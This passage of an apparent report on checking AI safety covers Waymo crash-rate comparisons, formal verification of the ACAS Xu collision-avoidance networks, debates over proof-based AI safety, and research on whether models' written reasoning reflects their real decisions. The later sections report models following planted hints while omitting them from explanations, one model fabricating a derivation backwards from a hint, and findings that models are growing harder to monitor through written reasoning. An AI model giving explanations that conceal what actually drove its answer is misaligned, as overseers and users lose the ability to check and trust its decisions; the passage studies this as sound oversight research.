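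| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The estimate for injuries has also been stable. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, made the same comparison after 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives their result as an 80% reduction.

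The size of the reduction depends on how Waymo calculates the human rate. It uses police reports from the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco therefore accounts for over half of the expected injury crashes but only 30% of the miles. If the San Francisco figure were twice the true rate, the overall reduction would still be about three quarters.

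People also fail to report many crashes to the police, while driverless-car companies must report even minor ones, so uncorrected police data make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this because, according to a national estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The unreported share may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there. For minor damage, Kusano and colleagues called their comparison inconclusive because they could not establish a matching human rate.

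### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that researchers reviewed the crash reports companies had sent to the federal regulator and kept only the crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met this standard, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

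The 68% reduction is based on a count of 64 Waymo crashes, and chance variation in that count gives a range of about 60% to 76%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from judging which crashes to keep. But even if the researchers should have kept twice as many Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human one.

The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it counts only crashes with injuries and covers a longer period, so the two figures do not directly conflict.

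Insurance claims avoid the gaps in police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. But NAMIC, an insurers' association, says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

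Together, these results support the claim that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the city streets where it operates. They do not support the same claim about driverless cars in general, because other companies do not publish the driverless mileage needed to calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes these companies by comparing the mix of crash types instead, but a company could have the same mix as human drivers and crash twice as often.

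### Deaths and better drivers

The data do not yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison, and it includes deaths in the serious-injury category instead of reporting them separately.

With so few deaths expected, the result could depend on how researchers classify a single case. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a crash in Dallas in which another car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would include this one if the comparison covered Dallas, though a count of deaths that Waymo caused might exclude it. Counting one death in 271.3 million miles instead of none would raise the upper bound on the death rate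 from 1.1 to 1.7 per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock's threshold is also stricter than it looks. The national death rate counts each death once, but when two cars crash, both cars' miles are in the total. A small fleet's rate includes every death in a crash with one of its cars, but not the other car's miles. Waymo avoids this mismatch by counting the vehicles in human crashes instead of the crashes.

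The average human driver is also an easier standard than a sober, attentive one. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure of 41% for the share of fatal crashes that involve alcohol. Removing those crashes would cut the human death rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and a fleet would then need to drive about 470 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate. The exact rate for sober drivers is unknown because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

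### Updates and new places

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, so it drove about 50 million more in the next three months. At that pace, a new version would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

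Checking is faster for more common outcomes. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a new version is no worse than human drivers. The fleet drives that far in under four weeks. Such a check might still miss a fault that appears only in unusual situations.

In one such fault, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the road. Waymo said it finished installing a software fix in November 2025. A year later, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after that date, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*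 (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so a count of crashes would have missed the problem.

Driverless cars face distribution shift in new places, as the sepsis alarm did. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, and its five areas get little snow. The 271 million miles therefore provide little direct evidence about a snowy city, where ice affects braking and snow can hide lane markings. Conditions also change in familiar cities. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

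### Simulation

Developers cannot wait for cars to drive billions of miles, so they add other kinds of evidence. Engineers have used mathematical proof for aircraft collision avoidance, but car developers mainly add simulation, near misses and prior evidence.

In a simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are direct evidence about deaths, which the road data lack. But replaying human crashes leaves out any new kinds of crash the software might cause, for example by discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassifies her, an error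 few human drivers would make.

A simulation also has to represent the sensors and other road users accurately. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, would have responded. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The result suggests that earlier braking could have saved her, but assuming ideal sensors removes much of the uncertainty in real driving.

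Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Its engineers knew by then what had gone wrong, so this result is weaker evidence that the software would avoid a future crash with an unknown cause.

### Near misses and prior evidence

Near misses, such as sudden braking or driving past a stopped school bus, happen far more often than deaths, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. If a car wrongly passed one stopped bus in 1,000, then 3,000 correct stops in a row would show with 95% confidence that a fix had lowered the rate.

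To draw conclusions about deaths, researchers must also assume that near misses lead to deaths about as often for driverless cars as for human drivers. This is risky because such ratios can differ, as they do in Waymo's injury data. Serious injuries or deaths occur in about 6% of injury crashes in the human comparison but in only 3 of Waymo's 183, or 1.6%. Using minor injuries to predict serious ones would therefore have understated Waymo's advantage. For another fleet, or for a rare fault at high speed, it could overstate the advantage.

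Prior evidence can reduce the number of miles needed. Suppose a fleet's death rate is either the human rate or one fifth of it, and we start by thinking the two equally likely. Each deathless 100 million miles multiplies the odds in favour of the safer rate by

e^(1.09 − 0.218) = 2.4.

It would take about 340 million such miles to become 95% sure of the safer rate. If injury data and simulations had already made us 90% sure, 86 million would be enough. But that lower figure holds only if the 90% is justified, which requires the earlier evidence to apply to deaths and to the current software. If we should have been 50% sure at the start, the same 86 million miles would leave us only 68% sure.

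## Aircraft collision avoidance and the reach of mathematical proof

ACAS Xu is an experimental system that uses neural networks to choose which way an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid other traffic. Researchers have proved that these networks never fail in certain ways, whatever the inputs within a stated range, whereas road tests can show only that a driverless car seldom fails. The proofs were possible because each network has just five inputs and about 300 units, and because engineers could write the rules it should obey as inequalities.

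### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a turn to the left or right at a weak rate (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong one (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
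- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The designers calculated a score for each advisory at 120 million combinations of these quantities, and the system picks the advisory with the best score. The resulting table of 600 million numbers needs over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network to reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes. This network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and vertical time. The system uses those two quantities to select a network and gives it the other five as inputs.

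In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks allowed a near-collision in 1.45 of every 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. But the inputs vary continuously, so no number of simulations can cover them all.

### Units that are on or off

Each unit in these networks adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies the function max(0, z) to the sum z. The unit outputs 0 if z is negative, when it is called "off", and outputs z if z is positive, when it is called "on". Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily.

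Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a verifier on this fact. To prove a rule, it searches for an input that breaks the rule. Take a network with one input x, two units and one output y:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose the rule is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. There are four cases to check.

| Unit a | Unit b | Possible x | Output y | Can y exceed 1? |
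|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | No |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | No |
| On | On | 0 | 0 | No |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | No |

No case allows a violation, so the rule holds for every x in the range, including values nobody has tested. If the limit were 0.5 instead of 1, the top row would allow x = 0.8, which gives y = 0.8. Anyone can confirm that counterexample by running the network.

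With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex delays splitting. Suppose it is looking for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. It starts with every value at 0 and repairs any that break a constraint. It raises y to 0.5, which requires unit a to output 0.5, so x must be 0.5. Unit b then receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so all the constraints hold and the search ends without a split. Reluplex splits a unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs to that unit have failed.

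It also narrows the range of each value as it goes. If x must lie between 0.2 and 1, then a is on and b is off, and neither needs splitting. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues tested ten rules. The table lists seven, with the total computing time for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

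| Situation | Rule | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear" is better than a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar | "Clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, broken by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead (two rules) | Never "clear" | Both proved for 42 | 11 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
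| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation, after "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | Broken by 1 | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the other three rules, each for a single network, in 6 to 50 hours. The researchers later decided that the 35 violations were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real fault, since the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to copy, and the researchers planned to retrain it.

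Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 combinations of rule and network within 116 seconds per combination. The rules held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The programs settled all five cases that Reluplex could not, though newer hardware accounts for some of the gain.

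The competition also covers much larger networks. The table shows how many queries the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled either way.

| Networks | Parameters | Rule | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories over ranges of position and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
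| VGG16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 of 18 |

Although the largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, the percentages don't show how difficulty grows with size, because different researchers proposed the queries for different networks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed those for the transformers and the 100-class classifiers, and it removed the easiest ones. The type of network also matters. For traffic-sign classifiers that store most of their weights as +1 or −1, no program proved any rule, although α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of 45 cases.

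The rules for image networks also cover very little of what a camera might see. In one set, verifiers settled 99 of 100 queries about whether a classifier keeps its label when an indoor robot's camera moves slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### How hard verification is in general

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving a 3-SAT problem. In 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, and each condition can be satisfied in any of three ways. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network and a query that has a solution exactly when the 3-SAT problem does. Unless P equals NP, which is still an open question, no method can verify every network of this type in time that grows only as a fixed power of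 the network's size.

Researchers often went further and assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Two disproofs in October 2026 showed that this hypothesis is false, so it can no longer be used to argue that verification must take exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, consider a weaker hypothesis still plausible. It rules out solving 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The network that Katz and colleagues construct is proportional in size to the 3-SAT problem, so under the weaker hypothesis nearly the same limit would apply to verification.

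The disproofs have not made verification any faster in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of the kind it studies would gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. All these limits concern the worst case, and the ACAS Xu queries show that real networks can be far easier to verify.

### What the proofs leave uncertain

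A proof about a network assumes that the network's inputs are right, but an aircraft's sensors are imperfect. ACAS Xu allows for this by averaging the scores over several possible states of the encounter, weighted by their likelihood. A rule can hold for the scores in every state and still fail for the averaged scores.

| | Left | Clear | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder at position 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
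| Intruder at position 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The network never gives "clear" the best score at either position, but the system would choose it. Julian and colleagues also describe adjustments that the system makes to the network's output scores. To verify the final advisory, engineers would have to verify the whole calculation.

The rules also concern one advisory at a time. Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on what the intruder does next, and its pilot may turn the same way. Katz and colleagues did not show that following the advisories prevents collisions, and left that to later work. Some verifiers can now check a network together with a model of its surroundings over a period of time, but such a proof holds only if other pilots behave as the model assumes.

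Most proofs also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so an output just below a limit in the proof may be just above it in the aircraft. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, with checks that kept the error small but did not guarantee a correct answer. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a limit may be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN was one of them. A program called ACT reported that the rule held for all 200 vision-transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT's answers may be right, and the competition accepted them because nobody had found a counterexample, but ACT made ten errors elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program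 can check, as Lean does for mathematics.

Even a flawless proof does not show that the rule captures safety. The 35 harmless violations show that a rule can be too strict, but a rule can also omit a danger that its authors never considered. Uber's designers, for example, had not allowed for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk, and any formal rules they wrote for their software would probably have had the same gap.

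### Guidance from aviation regulators

European regulators are still working out what evidence to ask for. The latest draft guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), extends its advice from AI that assists or works alongside people to "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency's first proposal for formal rules covers only assistance and human–AI teaming, and a second is planned for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. An unmanned aircraft that, without a pilot's approval, followed a network's advice to turn would probably fall outside the first proposal.

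The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. Manufacturers are also interested in proof. For the verification competition, Collins Aerospace submitted networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, and seven programs settled all 62 queries about them.

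### Why "is this a pedestrian?" has no such rule

Engineers can express "the intruder is directly ahead and less than a certain distance away" as inequalities on two of ACAS Xu's inputs. The inputs to a network that detects pedestrians in camera images are pixel brightness values, and nobody knows a set of inequalities that picks out the images containing a pedestrian. Engineers train networks for this task because they cannot write the rule down.

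Researchers therefore usually verify stability. They take a photograph x that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to every image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i.

For the vision transformers, δ was 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. A pedestrian moving one pace changes many pixels by far more than that, so the proof does not cover the next frame of the video. It also does not show that the original label was right, since a network can consistently mislabel a pedestrian as a lamp post under such small changes.

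One way around the problem is to use another network to represent the images. In a set of queries from the competition, a generator produces road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. Each query has only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries, 12 of them by finding violations. But such a proof covers only the scenes the generator can produce, which may not include fog or a vehicle on its side.

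Language raises the same difficulty. To check a filter for medical questions, researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, and drew a box around these lists. They then asked whether a small network classified every point in the box correctly. The box may leave out other ways of asking the same question, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

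### Guarantees that hold with high probability

When a network is too large for an exact proof, some verifiers give a probabilistic guarantee instead. They run the network on random inputs from the permitted range and use conformal prediction to calculate bounds that will contain the output for a new random input with, say, 99% probability. This scales better because the verifier needs only the network's outputs.

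As with photographs, the guarantee applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and real encounters are not random draws from the whole range. The few inputs that break the rule, which an exact proof would have ruled out, could occur every day if they correspond to a common approach to a busy airport.

### Whether proof can extend to advanced AI

Some researchers want proof to become the main safeguard for AI far more capable than today's. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only reliable way to control such systems, since even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is mathematically impossible. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier shows that the AI will meet the specification in that model, or bounds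 the probability that it will not.

Recent progress in verification supports part of their case. Finding proofs used to be the bottleneck, but AI is now good at finding them and at building verification tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of Vibecheck, the program that came second in the 2026 competition, over two months, and the organisers recorded no errors in its answers. Developers also may not need to verify the advanced AI itself. They could have it write an ordinary program with a proof that a simple checker confirms, or they could put a small verified controller between the AI and the aircraft to block any turn towards a nearby intruder. The controller's proof would hold however clever or deceptive the AI was.

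Critics doubt that this will work for the harms people fear most. A verified controller can enforce a minimum distance because distance is a number, but nobody has a comparable formula for "do not deceive the user" or "do not help build a weapon", and better theorem provers would not provide one. Scale also remains a problem for verifying the AI directly. Llama 3.1 8B, the small language model from the birth-prediction contest, has nearly 60 times as many parameters as VGG16, and the proofs for VGG16 concern changes to the pixels of particular photographs.

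The competition results support the critics here, because the size of network that verifiers can handle has grown much more than the range of rules they can check. Supporters reply that AI could also help people write specifications and world models, but someone would then have to check that the world model is accurate. A proof that the chance of a disaster is one in a million per year is only as reliable as the world model it assumes, and no one could observe enough years to test the figure directly.

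## Whether an AI's explanation describes its actual decision

Engineers cannot check most of a language model's decisions the way they check a turn in ACAS Xu, but the model can write a clear explanation for any decision. An inspector could use that explanation to verify the decision process if it accurately described the underlying computation, included everything that affected the decision, and were simple enough for a person to follow. The explanation is far easier to read than a log of every multiplication, but it may be false or omit the main reason.

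*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Each step must affect the answer. If reversing a step would leave the answer unchanged, that step was not a real reason for it. The written steps must also include whatever the answer depends on. For example, a model can find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm by working out the third side, 13 cm, and adding the three to get 30 cm. But if the question includes a false note that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may copy 32 into its last line, and the text will still look like a calculation even though the answer came from the note.

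Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning shows how the model worked. Among 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, Barez and colleagues counted 217 whose central claims relied on this assumption, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the counts are approximate.

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when the answer there was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

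In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that reason at length before answering. When a hint inserted in the prompt changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint.

1. Ask the model a question with four options and record its answer.
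2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the written reasoning relied openly on the hint.

One kind of hint, which only reordered the options, rarely got the models to switch to the hinted answer. With the other five kinds, the models switched in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, and they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The table shows results for five of the models. The second method also counted a reply as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain keywords, and the last column is based on keywords alone.

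| Model | Acknowledged in reasoning, Sonnet | Acknowledged in reasoning, second method | Mentioned in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% | 80% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% | 30% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. Young thinks the score was higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed between the studies. The judging method also affects the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by Sonnet's judgement. For the professor hint, the second method found an acknowledgement in 97% of cases and Sonnet in 54%, since a model's reasoning can mention the professor without presenting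 the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. These percentages therefore depend on the test as well as the model, and are poor evidence of how often a model's explanations are true in ordinary use.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Sonnet judged that models acknowledged a hint from an illicitly obtained answer key 79% of the time, but a statement that they had given the same answer before only 36% of the time. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 95% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

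A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained keywords about the hint in 93% of cases, but its answers never did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that this mismatch was most common when the hint cited the model's own earlier answer (72%) and least common when it cited the professor's opinion (39%).

### Incomplete or false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate about the rest, because a short text has to simplify a computation spread across a whole network. They reran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then replaced the written reasoning in the failed cases with three dots. This changed more than a fifth of the answers in many settings, so the reasoning had affected those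 answers even though it did not mention the hint.

They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% with the original question and reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Removing the hint and inserting the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and set of questions, so the reasoning was not just a justification added after the decision.

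When Zaman and Srivastava sampled many replies to each question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose steeply. For one model it was close to 90% with 16 replies. But if each reply had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 replies would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%,

and a user who read a single reply would still usually see no mention. More replies made little difference for two subtler hints. The language model that judged whether a reply mentioned the hint was also unreliable, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The results with the three dots held up when the researchers kept only replies that contained none of the hint's words.

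This objection shows that written reasoning can still have some value when it fails the hint test. But someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know the deciding factor, and an explanation that omits it is little help even if every sentence is accurate.

Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model could not have reached it without that reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, and another in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. Copying a planted answer requires no reasoning, so hint tests may understate how faithful explanations are on hard problems.

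Models need written reasoning for fewer and fewer problems, however. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without written steps, and that some changes in network design also improve this ability. Their measures are imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through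 written reasoning.

### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also look for a model's reasons inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the network relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when the researchers asked how it found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Like a model's stated confidence, such a description may reflect how people write about a task rather than what the network did.

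To trace how the model reached an answer, the researchers trained a substitute for part of its network, made up of 30 million "features". A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a given prompt, they calculated which features influenced which others in producing the answer, and drew the strongest links as a graph. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph linked Dallas to Texas, and linked Texas and "capital" to Austin. To test the graph, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence that Texas was a real step than a written explanation from the model would be.

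Tracing can also expose a false explanation. Barez and colleagues retell an example in which the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model's written derivation appeared to reach 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their substitute for the network did not reproduce it exactly, and they labelled the difference as error. They also did not explain how the network decides which earlier words to draw on, but Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to cover this.

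*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses two measures of how much a graph explains. Completeness is the share of the influence on each feature that comes from the prompt or other identified features rather than error. Replacement is the share of paths from prompt to answer that pass only through identified features. Replacement can be much lower because the untraced share grows with each step. If 80% of the influence at every step came from identified features, 0.8³, or 51%, would be traceable over three steps.

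Even a graph with no gaps would be an incomplete explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that such graphs show how strongly one part of a network influenced another, but not what function connects them. For example, a graph could show that 36 and 59 both affected the answer without showing that the network added them.

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a short program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had caused the error.

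One study asked an AI agent to predict, across many experiments, which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but for one tool, it identified the prompt part as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where it was. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular behaviour. The study did not test graphs like those of Lindsey and colleagues, which might do better. Anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does by trying it.

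### Two scores for the same decision

A credit model with a few named inputs is far simpler than a language model, and several methods calculate how much each input contributed to a decision. These methods can give different answers even when the model is completely known. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has high debts, and both are true of an applicant. Changing either fact alone would not reverse the refusal, so a method that changes one input at a time would find that neither contributed, while another method could divide the contribution equally between them.

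The simplest method changes one input at a time. Without the missed payment, the lender would still refuse because of the debts, so the missed payment scores 0. The debts score 0 for the same reason.

Another method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory and is the basis of a popular tool called SHAP. It adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. If f is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, the value for the missed payment is

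½ [f(missed payment) − f(neither)] + ½ [f(both) − f(debts)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½.

| Input | Changing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0 | ½ |
| High debts | 0 | ½ |
| Postcode, which the lender ignores | 0 | 0 |

Both calculations are correct, but changing one input shows what would have happened without it, while the Shapley value divides responsibility for the refusal among the inputs. Either result could mislead the applicant, who might conclude from the zeros that the debts were as irrelevant as the postcode, or from the halves that paying off the debts would get them halfway to a loan, when doing only that would still leave them refused.

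The result also depends on what the applicant is compared with. If a formula adds one point for every €1,000 of income, an income of €30,000 contributes +5 points relative to an average applicant earning €25,000, but −10 relative to a successful applicant earning €40,000. LIME, another common tool, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for altered versions of the case, so its scores can depend on how much the case is altered.

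### Different answers to the same input

An explanation of one run may not apply to the next. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. If a model assigns a 70% probability to "approve" and 30% to "refuse", two runs on the same application will produce different decisions 42% of the time.

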